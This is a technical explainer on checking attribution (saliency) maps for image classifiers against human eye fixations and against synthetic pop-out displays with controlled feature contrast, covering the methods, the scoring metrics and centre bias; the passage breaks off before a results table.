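# Validating attribution maps for image classifiers against known model sensitivities

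## What an attribution map is and why it needs checking

An attribution map is an array of scores for the influence of each pixel or region of an image on a classifier's output. It is usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used one to work out why a network had reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, and found that the evidence for "cow" lay on the one black sheep. Developers use such maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. But a map can be wrong, and the error is hard to spot by looking at the map. Checking it requires a standard of correctness to compare it with, and researchers have used several that do not agree.

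An image classifier is a function, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a numerical class score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The choice between score and probability matters, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points this out and uses the raw score for that reason. Write S(x) for the output for one chosen class on image x, and xᵢ for one pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 of these values, so an attribution map spreads the explanation of one number over a very large array.

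### Gradient methods

Gradient methods use derivatives of the class score with respect to pixels or to activations inside the network. They need access to the network's internals, but they produce a score for every pixel in one or a few backward passes.

The plain gradient is the oldest of those in common use. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the derivative then plays the part of the weight:

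mapᵢ = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

For colour images, each pixel's value in the map is the largest of its three channel values. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel value, xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The product is zero wherever the pixel value is zero, so if the software stores black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map, even when the classifier has recognised the ball correctly.

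That example comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, who were after a different fault, the speckled look of plain gradient maps. They found that the derivative at a pixel can swing widely between two images that no person could tell apart. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to the image n times and averages the resulting gradients:

map = (1/n) · Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x

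Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the maps they liked best, and beyond about 50 samples they saw little further change.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation, the case in which a feature has already pushed the score as far as it will go. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no credit, although x produced the whole output. Their remedy is to choose a baseline b, a reference image such as an all-black one, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from b to x:

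mapᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example this returns 1, the right amount. In general the scores add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network instead of on pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each a coarse grid that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of Aₖ and average it over the grid, which gives one weight wₖ per feature map. The attribution map is then

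map = ReLU(Σ wₖ · Aₖ)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and so keeps only evidence in favour of the class. In the networks they used, the last convolutional layer gave a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the image.

These formulas do not all estimate the same quantity. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, separates sensitivity, how much a change in the input changes the output, from the marginal effect that the input actually had on this prediction. The plain gradient measures the former; gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure the latter. (The paper's name for the marginal effect is "saliency", one more use of an overworked word.)

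### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the class score changes. They need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but they run it many times. The fill value is whatever a method puts in place of the pixels it removes.

Occlusion is the simplest attribution method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible.

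RISE covers many places at once. It draws small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, shifts them by a random amount, and multiplies the image by each resulting mask Mⱼ, so that the hidden parts fade to black. After N masks, the score of pixel p is

map(p) = Σ S(x · Mⱼ) · Mⱼ(p) / (N · E[M])

where E[M] is the average mask value. This amounts to the average output over the trials in which p stayed visible.

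LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, runs the classifier on each altered image z, and fits a linear function g of which superpixels are present by minimising

Σ π(z) · [S(z) − g(z)]²

The weight π(z) is larger for altered images closer to the original. A cap on the number of superpixels keeps the explanation short, and the fitted coefficients are the attribution.

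KernelSHAP runs a similar regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted the coefficients to equal Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a team should share a payoff. The Shapley value of region i averages the change in output when region i joins a set T of visible regions, over all possible T:

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] · [S(T with i) − S(T)]

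where d is the number of regions. They proved that the regression gives this result when an image with s visible regions gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], with C(d, s) the number of ways to choose s regions out of d. For ten regions, an image that shows just one of them weighs 0.1 and an image that shows five weighs about 0.0014. LIME would favour the nearly complete images; KernelSHAP gives equal weight to the nearly complete and the nearly empty.

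Most of these methods are about a decade old and still in use. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the plain gradient, RISE and other methods with its own, which searches directly for the combination of regions that best preserves the prediction.

Maps from two of these methods can differ for the same function even when both are computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because only that input ever limits the result. Shapley values assign half to each, because neither input raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. *Towards better understanding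 of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a more general result for a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and the occlusion of one feature at a time. It shows that the methods are equivalent when the model behaves linearly, and that otherwise each can give only a partial explanation. So even a correctly computed map needs checking, and someone has to decide what it should have shown.

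### Two meanings of "saliency map"

For years, researchers usually judged attribution maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that no ground truth existed for a quantitative test, so they looked through 200 randomly chosen images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Comparing maps with human gaze seemed more objective, and the field's vocabulary also suggested this comparison.

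In vision science, saliency is the tendency of a part of a scene to draw the eye. Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2026), in *Vision toolkit part 3*, warn that the term "saliency map" causes confusion even within gaze research, where it can mean a mechanism in the brain, a computer model's forecast of where people will look, or a heatmap of where they did look. The classic forecasting models compute contrast in colour, intensity and orientation and combine the results into one map. Researchers test such a forecast against a fixation map, which marks where viewers' eyes rested, usually blurred into a smooth density. Human gaze is the right standard for this test because it is what the model predicts.

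Simonyan and colleagues called their gradient images "class saliency maps", and the name stuck. These maps explain a classifier and involve no viewer, unlike the saliency maps used in gaze research. The two literatures stayed far apart. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) note in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that a comprehensive survey of deep models for visual saliency covered no attribution methods. Yet both kinds of map are arrays of scores laid over a picture, in the same colours and under the same name, so attribution maps could easily be scored with the recordings and formulas that gaze researchers already had.

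Selvaraju and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, using a network that answers questions about pictures. Over 1,374 pairs of question and image, they compared Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people looked to find the answer. The rank correlation was 0.136, compared with zero for random maps, which they took as a sign that the network located the relevant regions well. The correlation could be low because the network used different evidence than people did, or because the Grad-CAM maps did not accurately show what the network used, and comparing the maps with human attention cannot establish which. People also tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows (centre bias), and a classifier need not share this tendency.

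### Three candidates for the correct answer

The ground truth for an attribution map can describe people, the data or the model. For a photograph of a cow in a meadow, the first is where viewers look, perhaps mostly at the cow's head. The second is the pixels that carry the label "cow", which annotators approximate by drawing a box around the animal. The third is the pixels that change this classifier's output when they are altered, which may well be grass if the classifier learned from pictures in which cows nearly always stood on grass.

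Bounding boxes are popular because large datasets already include them. In a test called the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box. Petsiuk and colleagues object that such a test penalises a map for marking the road in a picture of a car, even if the classifier relied on the road to predict "car". Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar case in their own results, where Integrated Gradients marked the leaf under a cabbage butterfly as well as the insect.

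Plausibility is how well a map matches what people look at or expect, while faithfulness is how well it reflects what influences the model. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability to accurately explain the function the model learned. They tested faithfulness separately from plausibility by comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, and found a rank correlation of 0.254. Occlusion is a better reference for faithfulness than gaze because it measures the classifier's response, though its results depend on the grey patch. Gu and colleagues state the current position that a plausible heatmap is insufficient evidence of faithfulness, and that a test has to change the image and measure the model's response.

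An attribution map can look right to an expert and still misrepresent the classifier. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a small marker in the corner of the film. A classifier trained on these films to detect pneumonia could do well using the marker alone. If it did, the correct attribution map would be bright in the corner and dark over the lungs, and a doctor would probably take it for a malfunction. A map that highlighted the lungs would reassure the doctor, but it would be false and would hide that the classifier would fail at any hospital whose machine prints no marker. Comparing the maps with where radiologists look would also favor the false one. Even the ground truth in the data is ambiguous, because the disease is in the lungs but the marker also predicts the label.

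*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written with AI assistance, reports a small experiment of the same design with photographs of cats and automobiles. A white square of 5 by 5 pixels was added to the top-left corner of every automobile photograph in the training set. The resulting network classified 98.0% of test images correctly with the marker and 63.0% without it. A second network, trained without markers, classified 83.5% correctly with the marker and 86.5% without it. On marked images, the first network's attribution maps were brightest inside the square 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. The second network's maps were never brightest there with either method.

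So both methods pass on an easy case with a single small network. The results on clean images are harder to interpret. The peak still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time for the plain gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. Birchfield counts the higher figure in Grad-CAM's favour because the network still depends on that spot. That may be right, but the test records only where the map peaks, not how much the corner contributed to the output on each image, so it cannot show whether the map overstated the corner's contribution.

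### Feature contrast

Checking the amount of attribution as well as its location requires an image in which the relevant difference can be adjusted in steps. One example is a black screen with 48 identical grey bars and one brighter bar. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the grey bars are 0.5 and the bright one is 0.7. The feature contrast, meaning the size of the difference between a target and its surroundings in one feature, is therefore 0.2. With the rest of the image unchanged, lowering the bright bar to 0.5 reduces the contrast to zero, leaving no target to find, and raising it to 1 increases the contrast to 0.5.

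Vision scientists call such an image a pop-out display because the bright bar immediately attracts people's attention. A classifier may respond to the bar strongly, weakly or not at all. We can measure its response without an attribution method by running it on the display at several contrasts and comparing the scores. The model's sensitivity to the bar's contrast is how much its output changes for a given change in that contrast.

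A check built on such displays uses the classifier's measured sensitivity as the correct answer, rather than human gaze. An attribution map passes if its score for the bar changes with contrast as the classifier's response implies it should for that attribution method.

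## Checks against human eye fixations

A researcher scores an attribution map against human gaze by using a formula to compare it with a fixation map of the same image. The score measures plausibility. It may also be evidence of faithfulness, depending on what else can raise or lower it.

### From eye movements to a score

People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so their eyes jump from place to place, resting at each for a few tenths of a second. These rests are called fixations. An eye tracker films the eye with an infrared camera and works out where on the screen the person is looking.

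Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) describe a typical procedure in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. They seated viewers 93 cm from a screen, steadied their heads with a chin rest, and recorded one eye 1,000 times a second. They discarded the first fixation on each picture, because it began before the picture appeared, and any fixation that was shorter than 180 milliseconds or fell outside the picture. They centred a round spot on each remaining fixation, with a weight of 1 in the middle that faded almost to zero at 58 pixels, or two degrees of visual angle. To make a fixation density map, they multiplied each spot by the fixation's duration, added up the spots from all 25 viewers and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. They enlarged the Grad-CAM maps to the same size, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

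*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) divides the usual scores into two groups. AUC-Judd, shuffled AUC and NSS use the exact points that people fixated, while CC, SIM and KL divergence use the density map made by blurring those points. In the formulas below, A is the attribution map and G is the fixation density map.

AUC-Judd treats the attribution map as a detector of fixated pixels. For a given threshold, one calculates the share of fixated pixels above it and the share of all other pixels above it. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the score is the area under that curve. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, prove that this area equals the success rate in a guessing game. The player gets one fixated pixel f and one other pixel u and picks the one with the higher value in the map:

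AUC = P[A(f) > A(u)] + ½ · P[A(f) = A(u)]

A perfect map scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Shuffled AUC uses the same formula, but takes u from locations people fixated in other pictures in the dataset.

NSS, short for normalised scanpath saliency, is the average value of the map at the N fixated pixels, in standard deviations from the map's mean:

NSS = (1/N) · Σ [A(f) − μ] / σ

CC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two maps, taken pixel by pixel, and runs from −1 to 1:

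CC = cov(A, G) / (σ_A · σ_G)

For SIM (similarity) and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, one first divides each map by its sum, so that its values add up to one. Let P be the attribution map after this step and Q the gaze map. Then

SIM = Σ min(P, Q)

KL = Σ Q · log(Q / P)

SIM ranges from 0 for maps that do not overlap to 1 for identical maps. KL divergence, where lower is better, is 0 for identical maps and grows without limit as P approaches zero anywhere people looked.

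Multiplying every value of an attribution map by ten changes none of these six scores. The two AUC scores depend only on the order of the values, as *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) points out, and the other four rescale the map first. All six therefore assess how a map distributes its values within one image. They cannot show whether the value assigned to a bright bar grows by the right amount when the bar gets brighter, even if human gaze were the right standard for that.

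A ranking of attribution methods can also depend on which score is used. Kümmerer and colleagues invented a fixation density, so that the true answer was known, and worked out which map would do best on each score. No single map came first on all of them. The best map for NSS was the density itself. For CC and KL divergence, it was a blurred copy of the density, because those scores compare it with a gaze map that is also blurred. For shuffled AUC, it was the density divided by the general tendency to look at each place.

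### Centre bias on a small grid

Centre bias gives a good score to maps that contain no information about the picture. For example, on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, viewers might fixate the four cells marked F when the object lies a little to the left, and the cells marked O on other pictures in the dataset.

```
central blob    off-centre map   this picture   other pictures
0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0        . . . . .      . . . . .
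0 2 2 2 0       2 2 2 0 0        F F . . .      . . . . .
0 2 4 2 0       2 4 2 0 0        . F F . .      . . O O .
0 2 2 2 0       2 2 2 0 0        . . . . .      . . O . O
0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0        . . . . .      . . . . .
```

The central blob depends on neither the picture nor the classifier. Its values have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.13. In those units the middle cell is at 2.83, the ring around it at 1.06 and the border at −0.71. The four fixations land on one border cell, two ring cells and the middle, so

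NSS = (−0.71 + 1.06 + 1.06 + 2.83) / 4 = 1.06

For AUC-Judd, pairing each of the four fixated cells with each of the 21 others gives 84 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the fixated cell scores higher and 0.5 if the two tie. The middle cell scores higher than all 21 unfixated cells, which adds 21. Each of the two fixated ring cells scores higher than 15 border cells and ties with six ring cells, which adds 18. The fixated border cell ties with 15 border cells, which adds 7.5. The total is 21 + 36 + 7.5 = 64.5, so the AUC-Judd score is 64.5 / 84 = 0.77.

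Shuffled AUC replaces the 21 other cells with the four marked O. Under the central blob these have the values 4, 2, 2 and 0, exactly like the four fixated cells, so the score drops to chance. The off-centre map keeps most of its advantage:

| Map | NSS | AUC-Judd | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Off-centre map | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* reports the same effect with real data, where some gaze-forecasting models improved their AUC remarkably just by giving more weight to the centre. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) lists AUC, NSS and KL divergence as scores that favour centre-biased maps. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) suggest shuffled AUC for models that aren't expected to account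 for centre bias. Shuffled AUC therefore suits attribution maps, which aren't expected to account for it either.

Shuffled AUC can score a faithful map too low, though, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and the classifier's evidence is often there as well. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) tested a central blob without human viewers, by deleting parts of the image in the order given by the map and recording the classifier's output. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the blob scored 1.26, a random map 0.02 and the paper's own best method 8.33. Shuffled AUC also corrects only for viewers' tendency to look at the centre. If people look at a face in the corner of a picture of an office, that fixation still counts as correct, even if the classifier does not use the face.

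### How closely classifiers' maps match gaze

Three studies of classifiers on photographs show how much the match between attribution maps and human fixations varies, and which factors it varies with. None of them used shuffled AUC, so centre bias may affect all their results.

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded 45 people as they viewed 420 pictures from 12 categories, such as dog, snake, train and bed. Each picture appeared to the left or right of the point where the viewer was looking, so the viewer had to move their eyes to see it sharply. For the main comparison the researchers used only the first 150 milliseconds of gaze within the picture, roughly the time the brain needs for one pass through its visual areas. They compared these fixations with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet18, a standard convolutional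 network, and from vNet, in which the patch of image that each unit responds to grows from layer to layer much as it does in the human visual system.

The low resolution of Grad-CAM maps was one obstacle to comparing them with human gaze. People can look anywhere in a picture, but the peak of a map can only fall on a cell of the network's last grid, which was 7 by 7 in ResNet18 and 4 by 4 in vNet. The researchers therefore divided each picture into 16 blocks and counted how often the map's peak and the average human fixation fell in the same block. The two matched in 17.14% of pictures for vNet and 11.67% for ResNet18, compared with the 6.25% expected from picking a block at random.

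That chance level is too low, because almost all the average fixations lay in the four central blocks. If all of them did, a map that peaked in one of those blocks at random would match in 25% of pictures, more often than either network's maps did. The peaks of vNet's maps were mostly central, while ResNet18's lay further out, so part of vNet's lead may come from the central position of both its peaks and the fixations. vNet also did better in a second comparison, which used whole heatmaps and longer viewing. Its maps differed from the gaze maps by an average of 0.22 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.29 for ResNet18. A version of ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet differed by 0.32, although it classified 95.48% of the pictures correctly and the human viewers only 89.96%. As far as Grad-CAM shows, a network did not need to use the areas people looked at to classify the pictures accurately.

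Müller and colleagues used one network, ResNet-152 (a much deeper relative of ResNet18), and one attribution method, Grad-CAM, but varied how they collected the human data. Their 25 viewers sorted 60 pictures into six categories in three rounds. The categories were lighthouses and windmills (single objects), offices and dining rooms (indoor scenes), and deserts and wheat fields (landscapes). In the first round, viewers pressed a key for the category while the tracker recorded their gaze. In the second, they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their decision. In the third, they outlined the relevant area with a mouse.

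The researchers calculated the Dice score by keeping the top 5% of each map and measuring what share of the two areas overlapped. They calculated CC on the complete maps. The table lists Dice first, then CC.

| Source of the human map | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
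| Drawn outline | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.55 |

By the Dice score, the match with drawn outlines falls sharply from objects to landscapes. Two random areas, each covering 5% of the image, would overlap by 0.05 on average, so 0.06 is no better than chance. By CC, the same maps match equally well on all three kinds of picture. The size of the drawings may explain this. Together they covered 74% of the average indoor scene, against 18.5% for spontaneous gaze. Grad-CAM maps are broad too, and two maps might correlate just because both are broad. Müller and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because drawings and gaze correlated better on indoor scenes than on objects, even though their sizes differed much more on indoor scenes. They think the Dice score compares the main focus of two maps, while CC compares how they cover the whole image.

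The human maps did not agree with each other either. On landscapes, drawn outlines and spontaneous gaze overlapped by only 0.17, although the same people produced both. Viewers also often looked at things unrelated to the category, such as the middle of landscapes when nothing informative was there, or boats in pictures of lighthouses. Grad-CAM showed no sign of centre bias and did not highlight the boats. Müller and colleagues therefore attribute much of the poor overlap on pictures of objects to gaze rather than Grad-CAM. People can also recognise the general type of a scene without moving their eyes, and fixations are then a poor record even of the evidence people use.

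In 2023 Müller and colleagues left out vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch draw information from all the others, because they saw too little support for explaining them. Methods for explaining them are now available. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and ViM-Base, a Vision Mamba network that reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. The study used three image collections with gaze recordings. For the bird photographs, 25 non-experts first compared two similar species and then had three seconds to classify one picture. For the 1,083 chest X-rays, the gaze came from a single radiologist. For the 120 portraits, 20 people looked at each face for three seconds with no task.

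Each kind of network had its own attribution methods. For ResNet-50 these were Grad-CAM and two relatives, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which weight the feature maps by their measured effect on the output instead of by gradients. ViTLRP and MambaLRP pass the class score backwards through the network and divide it among the units of each layer. The correlations with gaze on test images were:

| Network | Attribution method | Birds | X-rays | Faces |
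|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Ablation-CAM | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| ViT-Base | ViTLRP | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| ViM-Base | MambaLRP | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

Both the network and the attribution method change from one row to the next, so the low figures for ViM-Base could equally be due to MambaLRP. The results therefore don't show that convolutional networks see more like people than Mamba networks do. The team also set MambaLRP's negative values to zero, because gaze has no counterpart to evidence against a class, so the comparison covered only part of each MambaLRP map.

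On X-rays, the choice of score reverses the ranking. Stefani and colleagues also calculated a Jensen–Shannon similarity, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that equals 1 for identical maps. ViM-Base reached 0.82, the highest value in the study, but its correlation was practically zero. They interpret this as a map that covered the right region but distributed its values wrongly within it. The scores could also come from a nearly uniform map, which would overlap well with any broad gaze map and correlate with none. The study has no uniform map for comparison.

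### The case for human maps

The argument for using human maps as a standard is that people have to read attribution maps, and a doctor has little use for a faithful map they can't understand. Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility is as important as faithfulness, and that an explanation can be valuable to its users without being strictly faithful. They use human gaze as a proxy for what people can interpret.

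A vision transformer computes attention weights, which control how much information each image patch takes from every other patch. Maps made directly from these weights tend to be noisy. Ayyar and colleagues multiply the weights through the layers and keep only those well above the average. Their RFEM-Class version also scales the weights by gradients of the class score. They compared the maps with gaze on 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, recorded while people tried to identify the architectural style. Of the seven methods tested, RFEM-Class agreed best with gaze, with an AUC-Judd of 0.81 and an NSS of 1.13. Grad-CAM, adapted to the transformer, scored 0.57 and 0.22.

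The team repeated the test on 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON, a dataset in which people pointed with a mouse instead of having their eyes tracked. A rival method, AttnLRP, matched RFEM-Class on SIM (both 0.72) and nearly matched it on CC (0.67 against 0.68), but its AUC-Judd was 0.49, about chance, against 0.61 for RFEM-Class. These gaze comparisons also omit the central blob that the team used in its deletion test, so we can't tell how much of the 0.81 on the buildings any centred map would have achieved.

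Human maps are useful for other reasons. Müller and colleagues cite evidence that people lose trust in a classifier that uses parts of the image that make no sense to them, even when it performs no worse. They also list several studies in which networks classified better after training on human attention. That is a good argument for training classifiers on gaze, but it does not make gaze a test of an attribution map, which should show what the classifier uses now, whether or not it should be using it.

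So gaze is a reasonable standard for limited purposes, such as choosing the more readable of two maps that other tests have found equally faithful, but a poor one for catching a classifier's mistakes. For the pneumonia classifier that relied on a corner marker, the false map would match gaze better than the faithful one. Edge detectors can also produce plausible maps without using a classifier.

### Two causes of a mismatch

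A low score has the two possible causes already met with Grad-CAM: a wrong map, or a classifier that uses different evidence than people do. High scores are ambiguous too:

| | Classifier uses what people look at | Classifier uses something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful map** | High score | Low score |
| **Unfaithful map** | Usually a low score | High score if the map marks what people look at |

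In one picture from the study by Müller and colleagues, a lighthouse stood in a town, and Grad-CAM highlighted a car. ResNet-152 may have relied on the car, since networks often use an object's surroundings, or Grad-CAM may have put the highlight in the wrong place. Covering the car and running the network again could show which explanation is right, but human fixations on the picture cannot, however many viewers take part.

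Müller and colleagues note that attribution maps show where the evidence is but not how the classifier uses it. Convolutional networks tend to rely on texture and people on shape, so a network's map could match human fixations on a windmill perfectly even if the network and people relied on different features of it.

Stefani and colleagues chose standard networks partly because, with an unusual design, an odd map could come from either the network or a failure of the attribution method. They also say that resemblance to human gaze does not by itself make a network or method better. Standard networks may well make attribution methods more reliable, but the comparison with gaze does not test this.

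Changing one thing at a time helps only a little. In the X-ray results for ResNet-50, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised the correlation with the radiologist's fixations from 0.15 to 0.35. The network, images and radiologist were the same, so the difference must come from the method. But Score-CAM is more accurate only if the network's evidence lay where the radiologist looked, and nobody knows whether it did.

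Changing the network while keeping the method is no more conclusive. Stefani and colleagues trained a second copy of ViT-Base with nearly all its internal weights frozen at their earlier values. On X-rays, the frozen copy's ViTLRP maps were closer to the radiologist's gaze than the fully trained copy's by Jensen–Shannon similarity (0.65 against 0.48), but less close by correlation (−0.04 against 0.16). The frozen copy was also less accurate, at 73.83% against 81.31%. Even if both gaze scores had favored the same copy, the frozen copy might have used different evidence, or ViTLRP might have described it less accurately.

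Gaze could decide between the two causes if we already knew that the classifier and the viewers used the same evidence. But learning that would require an experiment on the classifier, and we could then check the map directly against the experiment. The problem remains with simpler images such as synthetic displays, for which eye-tracking recordings also exist. If a classifier's output does not change with the brightness of the bar in a pop-out display, a faithful map of the effect of brightness is blank at the bar and matches human gaze poorly.

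## Synthetic displays with controlled feature contrast

The object that people look at in a photograph tends to differ from its surroundings in several ways. A red jacket in a snowy street is also darker than the snow and is worn by a person, and the photographer probably put it near the middle. A pop-out display removes most of these differences and keeps one, and the experimenter sets how large that difference is.

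### Building a pop-out display

To time people as they search, vision scientists create displays of similar items, the distractors, and change one feature of a single item, the target. When the target differs clearly in one simple feature, people find it about equally fast among five distractors or fifty. When it shares each of its features with some of the distractors, as a red square does among blue squares and red circles, every added distractor slows them down. *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* (Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues, 2020) explains that search becomes gradually less efficient as the difference between target and distractors shrinks.

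Experimenters hold everything else fixed because a second difference would make the result ambiguous. If the target is both brighter and larger than the distractors, people may find it quickly for either reason. Experimenters also leave out familiar objects and place the target at random, so that a habit of looking at the middle is not mistaken for a response to the feature. The eye groups evenly spaced items into rows and columns, so Kotseruba and colleagues shift every item in their displays by a few pixels.

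The same logic applies to a classifier, but changing only one feature is hard. Enlarging a black circle on a white background also darkens the image overall, and a classifier might respond to that instead of to the circle's size.

### SID4VAM

SID4VAM contains 230 synthetic images, with eye-tracking recordings from 34 people. *Psychophysical evaluation of individual low-level feature influences on visual attention* (Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues, 2018) describes how the images were made and how people responded to them. The images fall into 15 stimulus types, some with several versions, for a total of 33 subtypes. Each subtype has seven contrast levels, except one that has six.

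The seven levels start as equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1:

Ψ(x) = (x − 1) / 6, for x = 1, 2, …, 7

The researchers then convert these numbers to the range of each feature, though not always by simple scaling. For orientation, they take the arcsine, which gives angles of 0, 10, 20, 30, 42, 56 and 90 degrees between the target bar and the others. The last step is more than three times as large as the first. The table lists some of the types.

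| Stimulus type | What changes from level to level | Range | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Saturation of the distractors | Difference from target of 0 to 1 | 28 |
| Brightness | Lightness of the distractors | Difference from target of 0 to 0.5 | 14 |
| Size | Diameter of the target | 1.25° to 5° (distractors 2.5°) | 7 |
| Orientation | Angle of the target | 0° to 90° from the distractors | 7 |
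| Feature and conjunction search | Number of distractors | 2 to 34 | 28 |
| Rough surface | Texture of the background | Roughness exponent of 1.5 to 1.8 | 14 |
| Corner | Sharpness of a single corner | 180° to 15° | 7 |

In 126 of the images, the levels correspond to a difference between the target and the items around it. These images vary the target's colour, brightness, size or orientation, and three of the orientation types use mixed or patterned distractors. The search displays with 2 to 34 distractors keep the target's colour and angle fixed, so they cannot show how a response grows with feature contrast.

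Anyone who reuses the images should measure the contrast from the pixels, because the same stated contrast can correspond to different lightness differences. In the published brightness example with a dark background, the target has a lightness of 0.5 and the distractors 0.17, a difference of 0.33. The example with a bright background has the same stated contrast, but its distractors have a lightness of 0.66, a difference of only 0.16. In both cases the target stays the same grey while the distractors change. At the largest difference on the dark background, the formula makes the distractors as black as the background, so only the target is visible.

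The 34 participants looked freely at each image for five seconds in five of the stimulus types (48 images). For the other ten types (182 images), they first saw a target, then searched for it for as long as they liked. They ended each search by holding their gaze on the target for one second, or by pressing a key if they could not find it. Fourteen of the search images contain no target.

People's gaze loosely followed the contrast. In the search task, people looked at the target with probability 0.72 at the higher contrasts and 0.47 at the lower ones. In free viewing, the probabilities were 0.38 and 0.30. Search time fell as contrast rose, with a rank correlation of −0.57 for colour, −0.55 for size, −0.41 for brightness and only −0.18 for orientation. So even for people, one step of contrast in colour is not equivalent to one step in orientation.

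### The Saliency Index

Berga and colleagues score a map on these images with the Saliency Index, which earlier studies of the visual cortex had used:

SI = (S_t − S_b) / S_b

S_t is the energy of the map inside the target region, and S_b is the energy outside it. If energy means the average value per pixel, a map with an average of 0.6 on the target and 0.2 elsewhere has an index of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 2. The index is 0 when the two averages are equal and −1 when the map is blank on the target, and it has no upper limit.

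Unlike NSS or AUC, the index does not require human fixations. The map in the formula can be a fixation density, a gaze prediction or any other array of scores, and the experimenter knows the target region because they drew the image. However, the region has to stay the same size across displays. In displays where a row of aligned bars forms a contour, people found longer contours faster, but the index of their fixation maps was lower for those contours. Berga and colleagues attribute this to the larger target region, which would have needed more fixations to reach the same density.

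### Gaze-forecasting models on SID4VAM

The follow-up benchmark, *SID4VAM* (Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues, 2019), compared the recordings with models' predictions of where people would look. Some of these models are neural networks trained on gaze recordings, and others apply a fixed formula to the image. The table gives some of the scores.

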